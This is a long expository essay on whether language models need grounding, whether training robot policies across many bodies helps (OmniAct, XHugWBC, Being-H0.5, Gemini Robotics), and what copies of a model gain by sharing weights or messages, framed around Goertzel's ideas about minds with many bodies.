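Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that language models can't use language as people do, however fluent their output becomes. Their argument belongs to the enactive tradition that *The Embodied Mind* helped to found. In their view, language is something people do together, and it includes gestures, pauses and tone of voice, which writing only partly preserves.

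On their account, a speaker must have a body, take part in activities with others and have something at stake. They call the last condition precariousness. A living body breaks down unless it keeps acting to maintain itself, so things matter to it. Language models meet none of these conditions.

Birhane and McGann compare a chatbot to a video game that generates endless landscape as the player walks. A player who goes right up to a rock sees only a blur, and a user who presses a chatbot for details may similarly get vague or invented answers. The user and the chatbot can't clear up a misunderstanding by looking at something together, as two people can, because they have no shared experience.

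Birhane and McGann conclude that language models can't be used to navigate the real world because nothing reliably connects their text to it. That is too strong for a model connected to a camera and wheels. In Butter-Bench, three of the six models found packages in every attempt. The argument fits plain chatbots better, including Birhane and McGann's own example, the April 2023 version of ChatGPT.

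*Language writ large* offers one of several replies to the wider objection. It accepts that language models completely lack the connection to things that comes from sensing and acting, but suggests that some of their success comes from constraints within language itself, which are visible only in huge amounts of text. For example, people write about cups on tables far more often than tables on cups, so text partly reflects how the physical world is ordered.

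Barenholtz argues in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* that language never needed grounding, and that words get their meaning by producing more language and eventually coordinated action. But coordinated action can go wrong in ways that fluent language does not reveal. A coherent recipe can still produce inedible bread, and someone has to taste the bread to find out.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* is more cautious, noting that informed people disagree about how much human meaning depends on grounding, so a lack of grounding doesn't automatically rule out language models as models of the mind. The useful question is whether grounded and ungrounded systems differ measurably on a given task. If they don't, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters for that task.

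Researchers could answer this properly by training two models on the same text and giving only one of them pictures, touch or a robot to control. Both would then answer written questions about unfamiliar physical situations, such as whether a half-full bottle will tip over on a particular slope. If the model with the added experience did better however much text both received, text would be missing something important. If its lead disappeared as the amount of text grew, experience would be a faster way to learn things that text also contains. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes language models as a powerful tool for separating the contributions of language and the senses. Comparing commercial models can't separate them cleanly, because those models also differ in design and training data.

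Another experiment could test Birhane and McGann's claim about shared experience. A person and a robot would handle unfamiliar objects and agree on names for them. The next day, the person would introduce new objects and disagree with some of the robot's names. If the robot remembered the names, applied them sensibly and changed its usage for good reasons, it would be adjusting its language to the world it shares with the person.

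Testing a system's abilities can't settle whether it must also have something at stake to understand language. If having something at stake is part of what "understanding" means, a system with nothing at stake doesn't understand, whatever it can do. Someone who defines understanding by abilities would accept the same test results and conclude that the system does understand. A robot that must find its own charger is an awkward case for both sides, because it has to act to keep running, but anyone can recharge it after it stops.

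## Does learning to control many kinds of body make a model more capable?

A recording of one robot's movements directly fits only robots with the same build and controls, whereas the same text can help train any language model. Recordings are also scarce, since a person usually has to steer the robot through each demonstration. Cross-embodiment learning, or training one model on data from robots with different bodies, would let developers pool their recordings. It is also relevant to Goertzel's conjecture that the path to highly intelligent software is shorter for minds that aren't limited to one body.

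In robotics, a policy is the software that turns observations into actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models. Their developers start with a model trained on pictures and text, then train it on robot data to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands.

### Why a policy fails on another robot

A policy for a robot arm may output one number for each joint. If it was trained on an arm with seven joints and is then used on one with six, it outputs one number too many. Even if both arms have seven joints, the third joint may bend the elbow on one arm and twist the forearm on the other.

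Arms with matching joints can still differ in size. Take an arm with two equal links of length l, and let θ be the angle inside the elbow. The distance from shoulder to hand is:

d = 2l sin(θ/2)

To reach a cup 50 cm from the shoulder, an arm with 40 cm links needs an elbow angle of 77 degrees. The same angle leaves the gripper of an arm with 30 cm links 13 cm short of the cup. That arm needs an angle of 113 degrees. An arm with 20 cm links can't reach the cup.

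Developers can avoid part of this problem by having the policy command the gripper's position and leaving the joint angles to conventional software. But two arms may also need to grasp the same object differently. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed an object at the edge of a small arm's reach. The small arm could only grasp it from the side, with its gripper about 20 degrees from the table, while a larger arm grasped it from above.

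Changes in camera position also cause problems, because a policy learns where things are from where they appear in the picture. In simulated tests by Fan and colleagues, the model MolmoAct2 picked up objects 48% of the time in simple scenes, but only 27% of the time when the scenes varied more in their objects, lighting, instructions and the positions of camera and robot, even though it had trained on that type of robot.

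The same command can even produce different movements on a single arm. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, explain that a policy usually issues 10 to 50 commands per second, each of them a target such as a joint angle. A controller, a simpler program that runs 500 to 1,000 times per second, then calculates the torque, or turning force, that each motor should apply. A common rule is:

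τ = K(q* − q) + D(v* − v) + f

Here τ is the torque, q* and v* are the joint's target angle and speed, and q and v are its actual angle and speed. K is the stiffness, D is the damping, and f compensates for gravity and similar effects. Suppose the target is 0.1 radians away and the last two terms are zero. The motor applies 10 newton metres if the stiffness is 100 newton metres per radian, but only 2 if the stiffness is 20, which may be too little to lift the load.

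Software could restore the force by making the distance to the target five times as large. Yang and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a different controller may call for a different strategy. With a soft controller, a person steering a robot to insert a USB plug presses the plug against the port and slides it about until it goes in. Doing this with a stiff controller would jam the plug, so the person lines it up first. The best strategy for wiping a surface also depended on stiffness. At low stiffness, pressing down worked 80–90% of the time and carefully tracing the surface only 15–25%. At high stiffness, tracing worked 75–85% of the time, while pressing produced too much force.

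Robots also accept commands at different rates. *Being-H0.5* (2026), a technical report by the BeingBeyond team, describes one model that controls robots taking between 10 and 50 commands per second. If the model takes 100 milliseconds to plan its next commands, the slowest robot carries out one command from the old plan during that time and the fastest carries out five. The fast robot would jerk if the new plan ignored those five commands, so the model treats them as fixed and changes only later ones.

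### Ways to share one model

The most direct method gives each robot its own input and output layers around a shared network. One robot's input layer might convert seven joint readings into the network's internal format, and its output layer would convert the result into seven commands. A robot with 31 joints would have a different pair of layers, so only the shared network would learn from both robots. Yang and colleagues name CrossFormer and Octo as examples.

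Separate layers for each robot can handle any number of joints, but a new robot's layers start out untrained. *Being-H0.5* argues that separate layers also use up the model's capacity and hide what robots have in common. Two grippers may follow the same path, but each robot's layers have to learn it from that robot's own data.

BeingBeyond's alternative is a common action space, a long list of numbers in which each slot has a fixed physical meaning. Some slots hold hand positions, and others hold joint angles, gripper width or the speed of a wheeled base. Each robot fills the slots that apply to it and leaves the rest at zero. The list can also describe human hands, so the model can learn from 16,000 hours of first-person video of people. The person's wrist counts as the robot's hand, and finger movements go in slots reserved for fine manipulation.

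The numbers in the list keep their real units, so a 10 cm movement is the same number on every robot. Many methods instead rescale each robot's movements to a range such as −1 to 1, so 0.5 might mean 10 cm on one robot and 30 cm on another.

*Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (Xue, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one list of 32 joints for humanoid robots. A robot with only legs fills 12 places, and the rest are set to zero. Zero can also be a real joint angle, so it helps that the policy, XHugWBC, separately receives an indicator of which joints it can control. It also receives a map of how the joints connect.

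To get enough variety, Xue and colleagues trained the policy in simulation on random variations of a template robot. They couldn't vary a limb's mass, centre of mass and resistance to turning independently, because some combinations don't describe any possible object. They therefore put these numbers in a matrix J, which describes a possible object only if it is positive definite, roughly the matrix equivalent of being greater than zero. Every such matrix can be written as J = LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix and Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns swapped. The program changes L at random and recomputes J, which is always valid, much as the square of any number except zero is positive.

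Fan and colleagues give their policy, OmniAct, a more detailed description of its body. The description includes each joint's location, direction of movement and current state, all measured from the camera's viewpoint, so the policy can relate an elbow to a shelf it might hit. The policy outputs one movement for each joint described, up to a fixed maximum.

Other methods align the robots' motions, since robots that move differently may still do the same thing to an object. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, trained policies to predict features that look similar whichever robot is acting. They tried boxes around the objects to be handled, descriptions such as "move left and down", and the gripper's future path across the camera image. The path generally helped most. The policy didn't have to predict the path during use,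 so most of the benefit came from learning to predict it during training.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Motion Transfer, a method that also aligns different robots and extracts what their movements have in common. The report on this Google DeepMind model describes the method as a new architecture and training recipe, but explains its aim more fully than how it works, which makes the results hard for outsiders to reproduce.

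A policy can also infer what its commands do by comparing them with their results. Yang and colleagues first record some movements, possibly from a different task, under the current controller. Each step pairs a command with the position the joints reached. If a joint keeps stopping short of its target, for example, the controller is probably soft. A network summarises 128 such steps before the task begins, and the policy uses the summary throughout. The policy also receives a line of text that names the controller's type and settings, so it doesn't have to infer everything from movement.

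This raised average success on real robots by 33 percentage points over a policy trained on the same pooled data without the recorded movements. Success was 50% with types of controller absent from the training data and 52% with new controller settings. Both figures are for unfamiliar controllers, and a policy that moves to an unfamiliar robot faces other changes too.

### More data for the same robot

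Data from other robots could make up for a shortage of a robot's own data, give a model a better start on a new body, or teach it something that doesn't depend on any particular body. The simplest of these benefits would be better performance on a robot the model has already been trained on.

Open X-Embodiment (2023), an early large collaboration, combined datasets from many types of robot and used them to train a family of models called RT-X. Abdolmaleki and colleagues credit it with showing that training on varied robots helps. But Yang and colleagues point out that in this kind of data, each robot has one controller and appears in its own laboratory. The policy can infer the controller from the background, so it never has to deal with the same command having two meanings. Sridhar and colleagues describe the results of cross-embodiment learning for handling objects as mixed. Policies trained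 on many robots often did little better than policies trained only on data from the robot they controlled.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested whether data from other robots improves a model's performance. They used three robots: the humanoid Apollo, a pair of Franka arms, and ALOHA, which has two arms and works mostly at a table. They compared a model trained on one robot's data with two models trained on data from all three, one with Motion Transfer and one without. The tests included unfamiliar objects, surroundings and instructions. Data from the other robots generally improved performance, and Motion Transfer increased the gain. The researchers alternated the models on the same robot to keep the comparison fair, but Google DeepMind built the models, chose the tasks and scored the results.

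BeingBeyond compared one model shared by five robots with a specialist model for each. The robots ranged from a six-joint arm with a gripper to an upper-body humanoid with 31 joints, and each task had 30 to 60 minutes of demonstrations. BeingBeyond ran the tests itself, but the people who scored them didn't know which model was running. The specialists did best in most categories. The shared model was only slightly behind on tasks that required spatial precision, many steps or two hands, and it outperformed the specialists in several settings where the robots' tasks overlapped. *Being-H0.5* suggests that the shared model benefited from more practice at common sub-skills, such as approaching an object and handling a lid.

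Sharing worked much less well without the large pre-training dataset. Specialist models trained only on the demonstrations still learned useful skills, but a shared model trained the same way did considerably worse than its specialist counterpart. So training one model on several robots can make it worse if it has to learn their differences from a few hours of data. The pre-training data also included 14,000 hours of robot recordings and 5,000 hours of material that connects pictures with text, and it covered 30 types of robot in all. Because the comparison removed all of this data at once, it doesn't show whether the human videos, the other robots or the text made the difference.

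The experiments with controllers suggest how the harm arises. If half the wiping demonstrations show a robot pressing down and half show it lightly tracing the surface, a policy that can't tell which controller is active learns a blend of the two. That blend may be too gentle for the soft controller and too forceful for the stiff one.

### A better start on a new body

Because robot designs keep changing, cross-embodiment learning could be useful even if a shared model never beats a specialist on familiar robots. Sridhar and colleagues tested adaptation to new robots in simulated kitchens. They trained policies on three types of arm, then gave them 50 human demonstrations per task on each of three new robots. The tasks were moving objects into and out of a sink, turning on a tap and setting a mug upright.

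With the extra features, 3,000 demonstrations per task from other robots often worked at least as well as 900 from the same type of robot. This was true for two new arms with a gripper that had appeared in the earlier data. For an arm with an unfamiliar gripper, the other robots' data was still clearly worse. All the robots used the same controller and the same kind of command, which made the test relatively easy in that respect.

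XHugWBC provides stronger evidence that practice with other bodies can improve the final result. Xue and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated humanoids that it hadn't trained on, and trained a specialist policy for each one. In reinforcement learning, the return is the total reward a policy collects. XHugWBC's return was about 85% of the specialists'. Neither it nor the specialists ever fell, and their average errors in following commands were as follows:

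| Command | Specialists | XHugWBC |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.060 m/s | 0.084 m/s |
| Sideways speed | 0.079 m/s | 0.116 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.121 rad/s | 0.160 rad/s |
| Body height | 0.044 m | 0.044 m |
| Angle of the pelvis | 0.138 rad | 0.097 rad |

The researchers then continued to train XHugWBC on each robot separately. It learned much faster than a policy trained from scratch, and its return ended up about 10% higher than the specialists'. The fine-tuned policies had more practice in total, so the comparison isn't entirely equal. But if the specialists had stopped improving, more practice on the same body wouldn't have closed the gap, so the experience with other bodies must have helped.

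Training on varied bodies wasn't enough to produce this advantage. Xue and colleagues trained two earlier designs, MetaMorph and MorAL, on the same kind of random bodies, and after fine-tuning, those policies performed at best about as well as the specialists. How a network represents a body apparently affects whether it can use what it has learned on other bodies.

Google DeepMind's July 2026 post *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a model that runs on the robot's own computer and also uses Motion Transfer. It can reportedly adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

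That would make a new robot easy to set up, and the post shows the model running on three quite different platforms. But Parada gives no success rates for them and doesn't compare the model with one trained only on the new examples, so we can't tell how much training on the earlier robots helped. Google DeepMind has released the model only to early-access partners, which limits who can check the claim.

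### Skills without practice on the same body

A harder test is to give a robot a task that only other robots have practised. Abdolmaleki and colleagues chose 28 such tasks. ALOHA's own data, for instance, had little vertical movement, so the researchers asked it to hang tools on an upright panel, which only the Franka arms had done. They asked the Franka arms to open drawers, and the humanoid to open a wardrobe. Models trained on one robot's data did poorly, while the complete model did significantly better. The benefit depended on how much data the robot already had:

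| Robot | Its own data | Adding other robots' data | Also using Motion Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Large amount | Less effective by itself | Increased the benefit |
| Franka arms | Moderate amount | Helped | Helped further |
| Apollo | Scarce | Largest gain | Smaller effect |

The humanoid gained the most from other robots' data because it had the least of its own. Motion Transfer helped it less, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest that alignment becomes harder as bodies become less alike.

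The scoring gives partial credit. A robot that picks up a belt and carries it towards a hook without trying to hang it gets 0.8 out of 1, so a good average score could include many unfinished tasks. The researchers therefore also measured complete successes, and report that the robots finished tasks that they had no data for.

*Being-H0.5* describes a weaker version of the same effect. Its shared model controlled a humanoid called Adam-U on tasks that only other robots had demonstrated, such as turning over a parcel to scan it, putting things in a drawer and stacking blocks. Its success rate was low and its movements were less precise. The paper calls this the first known evidence that such a model can complete a task on a real robot without data from that robot doing it, but that claim is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's results from the year before.

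Adam-U mainly learned the order of the steps from the other robots. It reached for the drawer's handle, pulled, and tried to put the objects in before closing it. That order is the same for any robot with a hand, but how far to turn each joint differs between robots, and Adam-U often got that wrong.

In these two studies the task was new to the robot, but the model had trained on that robot. Fan and colleagues tested whether a policy can control an arm it has never encountered. They generated random arm designs in simulation and discarded 84.4% because the arms collided with themselves. Of the rest, 97.5% failed a check of their ability to grasp objects, so about one design in 250 survived. The paper's title refers to one million arms, but its data table lists 800,196 arms and 1,029,605 recorded movements.

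The researchers then tested OmniAct on simulated arms and scenes that it hadn't trained on, and on two real arms that were also new to it:

| Policy | New simulated arms | Real Franka arm | Real OpenYAM arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 63.0% | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Same training data, but no description of the body | 57.9% | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2, in a version made for each real arm | 14.7% (Franka version) | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
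| π0.5, trained on the Franka arm | 17.8% | 13 of 20 | Failed or acted unsafely every time |

The description of the body made little difference on the simulated arms, most of which resembled some arm in the training data. It mattered far more on the OpenYAM, which is smaller and lighter than nearly all of them. Apparently, a policy trained on many similar arms can infer most of what it needs from the camera, but it needs a description of the layout when the arm is unusual.

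OmniAct's lead over MolmoAct2 on the OpenYAM is less certain. With 20 attempts each, two equally good policies would show a gap of 13 to 7 or wider about 11% of the time. The low scores of MolmoAct2 and π0.5 in simulation also partly reflect what they were designed for, since neither had trained on a large variety of arms.

OmniAct also did better than GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that did so well in mathematics. On the tasks both attempted, with a limit of 500 steps, OmniAct succeeded 64.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 41.1%. With 1,000 steps, GPT-6 Astra kept trying different solutions and reached 54.8%. Its results come from a small sample, with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. OmniAct has only 400 million parameters, so for now a small model with suitable practice can control an unfamiliar arm better than a model with much broader training.

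Training on half of the arms lowered OmniAct's success to 56.5%, and training on an eighth lowered it to 36.2%. Each arm contributed only about 1.3 recorded movements, so the smaller sets had less data as well as fewer bodies, and either could explain the drop. The researchers could have separated the two effects by comparing training on ten movements from each of 100,000 arms with training on one movement from each of a million.

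Xue and colleagues also ran XHugWBC on seven real humanoids that were new to it, without further training, and it completed its tasks on all of them. When they ordered the robots to walk at 0.6 metres per second, the average error in speed ranged from 0.062 to 0.131 metres per second. Every robot was less accurate than in simulation. The error was 27% larger for one version of the Unitree G1 and 108% larger for the Dobot Atom. The researchers attributed the larger gaps to gears, joints and other mechanical details that differ between robot models.

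These results provide fairly good evidence that a policy can learn more than the habits of one body. But OmniAct and XHugWBC seem to have learned mostly how the right movement depends on the body, and little that is independent of it. Xue and colleagues found that XHugWBC's internal representations of robots cluster by the arrangement of their hip joints and, within each cluster, vary with the number of waist joints. OmniAct changes its grasp to suit the length of the arm.

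The gains are also narrower than Goertzel's conjecture would require. All the tests involved walking or handling objects, and the bodies within each study were similar. OmniAct controls single arms, and XHugWBC controls humanoids that all receive the same kinds of command, such as speed and body height. Neither study tested whether a model that had controlled many bodies became better at planning, mathematics or anything else that doesn't involve movement.

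### Running many bodies in turn

A set of weights that can run both ALOHA and Apollo is only partly flexibly embodied in Goertzel's sense. It isn't tied to either robot, but an engineer, not the model, decides which robot gets a copy. Each running copy then controls the robot it is on. If each running copy counts as a separate mind, there are two minds with one body each.

To switch bodies by its own criteria, a system would need information about what each body is good for. Given a long arm and a humanoid with nimble fingers, it should choose the arm to fetch a parcel from a high shelf and the humanoid to untie the string. OmniAct's description of its body contains some of this information, such as where the joints are and how they move, but the policy uses it only to control the arm it has been given. Parada describes a separate planning model that can coordinate different robots as a team,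 which is closer to what Goertzel had in mind.

Cross-embodiment models suggest how a mind could change bodies without losing the patterns that Goertzel places in the body. These models keep general knowledge about bodies in their weights and get details of the current body from a description or a short record of commands and their results. A new body requires new details, but the weights stay the same.

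A copy can more easily lose what it learns while working, because that information is in its temporary memory and not in the weights. A new copy started on a second robot has no record of the parcel the first robot just dropped behind a shelf.

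## What does one mind gain by acting in many places at once?

When a robot drops a parcel behind a shelf, a copy of its software on another robot can learn of it only if the information is sent. How well copies can share what they learn bears on whether a fixed amount of computing power is better used to build one mind or several that communicate. Goertzel left that question open in 2006 and thought nobody could answer it without extensive experiments.

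His own guess was a community of minds that are partly separate but more unified than people are. Separate minds can try different ways of thinking, and the community can keep the ones that work. But he thought that a society like ours wastes nearly everything its members learn, because they communicate mainly through language and have to reduce each thought to a simple string of words before sharing it. The direct exchange of thoughts he planned for Novamente would avoid this, although he expected that recipients often wouldn't understand the thoughts they received.

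Copies of a neural network have two ways to share what they learn. They can exchange weight changes, which alter what each copy knows from then on but require the networks to have the same structure. They can also exchange messages, which work between almost any two systems but only add to the recipient's context.

### Averaging what copies have learned

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that the first channel gives digital minds a large advantage over people. He contrasts digital computers with analog hardware that learns to exploit the quirks of its own components, according to the abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Such hardware could use very little power, but its knowledge would be lost when it broke. Another analog machine could learn from it only by imitating its outputs, a process Hinton calls slow and painful.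 Digital copies behave identically on different machines, so they can study different data and average the changes to their weights.

*DiLoCo*, a training method from 2023, shows how the averaging works. As *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes it, M copies start with the same weights θ. Each copy trains on its own for H steps and ends with slightly different weights θₘ. The program then calculates how far each copy has moved, averages the differences, uses the average to update θ, and sends the new weights to every copy. In the simplest case, the update is:

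θ_new = θ − (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ)

This is the average of the copies' weights. If a weight starts at 0.50 and four copies change it to 0.54, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.56, all four continue from 0.53. The full method also adds momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

Averaging works because the copies started with the same weights and haven't diverged much. Networks trained separately may store the same features in different places. One network might use its first unit to detect edges and its second to detect colours, while another does the reverse. Averaging them would make each unit half an edge detector and half a colour detector, and it would do neither job well. This is a simple case of the problem Goertzel describes, where the recipient can't understand the thoughts it receives.

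*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that, with up to eight copies, the method has matched ordinary training at predicting text, even when each exchange took several seconds. It adds that researchers have paid much less attention to how well the resulting models do on later tasks.

Hinton thinks this kind of sharing is one reason that large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. But a single copy that worked through all the data could probably have learned about as much, so sharing mainly saves time. It also happens during training. Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and the other copies learn from a conversation only if the developer later trains the model on it.

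### Thirteen years of talking

Hinton claims that averaging weights makes digital copies "millions of times more efficient" than people at sharing information, according to the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. We can check the size of that number by comparing how much information a weight update and human speech carry.

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, estimated that people speak at about 39 bits per second, whatever their language. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* reports that the 17 languages in the study carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable. To reach 39 bits per second, a speaker needs 7.8 syllables per second in a language with 5 bits per syllable, but only 4.9 in a language with 8.

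An update to one billion weights, at 16 bits each, is 16 billion bits. The time needed to send it depends on the channel:

| Channel | Bits per second | Time to send the update |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 39 | 13 years |
| A language model writing 100 tokens per second | At most 1,561 | 119 days |
| A network connection of 1 gigabit per second | 1 billion | 16 seconds |

The figure for the language model assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which allows up to 15.6 bits per token. The network connection is about 26 million times as fast as speech, so Hinton's "millions" is about right for raw bits.

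However, raw bits greatly overstate how much useful knowledge the update contains. The estimate for speech measures how hard it is to guess the next syllable, while 16 bits is the storage space each weight takes up, much of which may be unnecessary. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), copies exchanged updates at 4 bits per number with no sign of worse performance, which would reduce the 13 years to just over three.

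The copies may not have to send every number either. In SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), they exchange updates infrequently and send only the largest changes. If 1% of the billion changes are enough, and each takes 4 bits for its value and 30 for its position, the update is 340 million bits, which would take 101 days to say.

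An update also can't contain more information about the world than the data it came from. Suppose a copy trains on a text of one million characters, or about 8 million bits. Another copy with the same weights and training program could produce exactly the same update from the text, so sending the text would be enough. A person could read the text aloud in about 19 hours. The update is 2,000 times as large as the text because it lists the change to every weight. Sending the update saves the second copy the work of training.

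Speech can be the better way to share a single fact. Telling someone that a shop closes at five takes about two seconds, and the listener can use the fact immediately. Training a network on the same sentence might change a billion weights slightly without making the network reliably recall the closing time. Hinton is right that digital copies can share skills in a way that people can't, but the number of bits doesn't measure how much more useful knowledge they share.

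### Pooling the experience of robots

Robots have more to gain from pooling experience than language models do, because physical experience accumulates slowly. Pooling helped Google DeepMind's humanoid, which had few recordings of its own, but a few hours of demonstrations weren't enough for BeingBeyond's shared model.

Those projects pooled recordings before the robots started work. A fleet could also share what it learns while working, which would help most with rare events. Suppose one parcel in a thousand has a loose strap that catches on the gripper, and each robot handles 100 parcels a day. In a 30-day month, a robot working alone would collect about three examples of the problem, while a fleet of twelve could collect about 36.

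Pooling examples from many robots doesn't make each example more informative. Twelve robots in one warehouse may keep handling the same kinds of parcel, while a single robot that moved between twelve warehouses might handle fewer parcels but a wider variety.

Averaging can also destroy knowledge about an individual body. Suppose one robot's gripper lands 4 mm too far left and another's lands 4 mm too far right. Each learns to correct its own error, but the two corrections average to zero, and both robots miss again. A shared model therefore needs to keep such details separate, for example in a short record of how each robot responds to commands. It can pool lessons that hold for the whole fleet, such as that straps catch on grippers.

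### Which tasks gain from more agents

In practice, language-model agents usually share information through messages, so experiments with them come closer to Goertzel's original question. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked in isolation and a program combined their results. In the second, an agent called the orchestrator directed the others, dividing up the work and combining the results. In the third, the agents discussed the task among themselves. The fourth had both an orchestrator and some discussion.

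The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions. The changes in this table are relative, so the 81% gain in finance means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | One agent's success | Change with isolated agents | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
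| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Using a command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Discussion worked best for web searches and office work, but the gains were only 9% and 6%. In Minecraft, even the best team did 39% worse than a single agent.

The financial tasks divide naturally into parts that can be done at the same time. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news while another looks through official filings and a third studies the effect on the company's operations. A single agent did these things in turn and didn't search widely enough.

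Crafting an object in Minecraft is hard to divide among agents because each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs hardly needed doing. The agents then used up much of their budget on messages about the task.

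Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as equal, but they matched the maximum number of rounds of work. By their own estimate, the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. Part of the gain in finance may therefore have come from extra computation. The teams' losses in Minecraft are more convincing because they occurred despite that extra computation. The small differences in software and command-line work are uncertain because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each kind.

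In the study, teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. If the pattern holds, newer models will need teams for fewer of these tasks, though teams may help again on harder ones.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled computation more strictly by giving single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as the author of a book, then the university where she taught, then the year it opened.

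With a budget of 500 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 37.6% for teams that passed the problem from one agent to the next and 38.0% for teams that debated. These differences are small, but the single agents also tended to use fewer tokens than their budget allowed. The teams did better with only 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement. At every larger budget, a single agent was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

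Some individual scores were exceptions. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% alone and 66% in two of the teams with the same 500-token budget. Tran and Kiela found that a single call to Gemini often shows much less thinking than its budget allows, while several calls show more in total. The teams may therefore have done more reasoning on the same nominal budget.

Tran and Kiela explain the general result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M a message written from C. Then:

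I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes. An agent that had the material could write the message itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done. So an ideal single agent with all the material can't do worse than a team that works from summaries of it.

A real model, unlike an ideal one, may overlook a fact in the middle of a long, cluttered context, while a team that gives each agent a short passage may find it. Tran and Kiela accept that a team can do better in such cases, because the theorem compares the message with the full context, not with the part the model uses.

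The theorem also doesn't cover teams whose members find new information. In the merger example, the agent that reads official filings may find something a single agent never would have. Its message then adds to what the team knows, even if it leaves out most of the filing.

On Goertzel's question, these results suggest that one mind works better when all the information is in one place and each step depends on the last, while several minds work better when there is a lot to look at and they can look at it separately. Physical work is often of the second kind, because a camera in one room can't see what is happening in the next.

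### Coordinating several robots

A software agent can open two websites within a second of each other, but a robot has to travel between places. Some jobs, such as lifting both ends of a sofa, also need actions in two places at once, and a single robot can't do them just by moving faster.

Even so, adding robots eventually stops helping. Suppose that clearing a room takes one robot 60 minutes of work, of which 50 minutes can be divided up and 10 can't. Suppose also that coordination costs one minute for each robot. The time with n robots is:

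T = 10 + 50/n + n

One robot takes 61 minutes to do the whole job, and seven take about 24. With 25 robots, the divided work takes only two minutes, but coordination brings the total to 37.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that Google DeepMind introduced in July 2026. The planner processes video, plans the steps of a task and passes each step to a separate model that controls the motors. It can also direct different robots as they hand parts of a job to each other. For instance, a wheeled robot could work on smooth floors and a humanoid on uneven ground. In Google DeepMind's demonstration, the planner coordinates the humanoid Apollo 2 and the two-armed Franka F3 Duo.

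Neither this post nor Parada's announcement of the same family of models gives a success rate for teamwork or compares it with one robot doing the same job. Hansen and Xu do report how well the planner tracks a task's progress. It correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame came from 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was more accurate at finding the moment when an important event happened, scoring 91.3% with an average error of 0.96 seconds.

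Teamwork depends on both abilities. A robot that misjudges its partner's progress may arrive too early and get in the way, or too late and keep its partner waiting. An error of a second matters much more when one robot hands another a glass than when it puts down a box for the other to collect, because the first robot must not let go of the glass until the second has a firm grip.

### One mind with many bodies, or many minds

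It isn't clear from the posts whether one instance of the planner directs both robots or each robot has its own. A single instance would make the pair a candidate for multiple embodiment, while separate instances that coordinate by sending messages would be closer to a mindplex.

The argument for calling such copies one mind is that they share the same weights, which hold nearly everything a model has learned about language, objects and people. Goertzel defines a mind as a set of patterns, and by that definition two copies are almost the same mind. They also use words the same way and would react alike to the same context, so each could predict the other far better than one person can predict another. When two copies exchange notes, it may be more like a person reading her own diary than two people writing to each other.

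The case for a mindplex is that the copies have the same general knowledge, but what each does next depends on information that only it has. Suppose a manager tells one robot to take a delivery to door 3 and another to take it to door 5. A single mind would have both instructions and could ask which was right. The two copies will set off in different directions, and neither will know there is a problem until they communicate.

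Goertzel's bandwidth test for separate bodies gives a similar answer if we apply it to minds. A model with one billion weights typically reads all of them for each token it writes. At 16 bits per weight and 100 tokens per second, each copy moves 1.6 trillion bits internally every second. The tokens one copy sends to another carry at most 1,561 bits per second, about a billionth as much.

The mindplex reading therefore fits copies in use better, if each is intelligent enough to count as a mind. Separate minds can still coordinate, as many OpenAI agents did by exchanging messages in an incident in July 2026.

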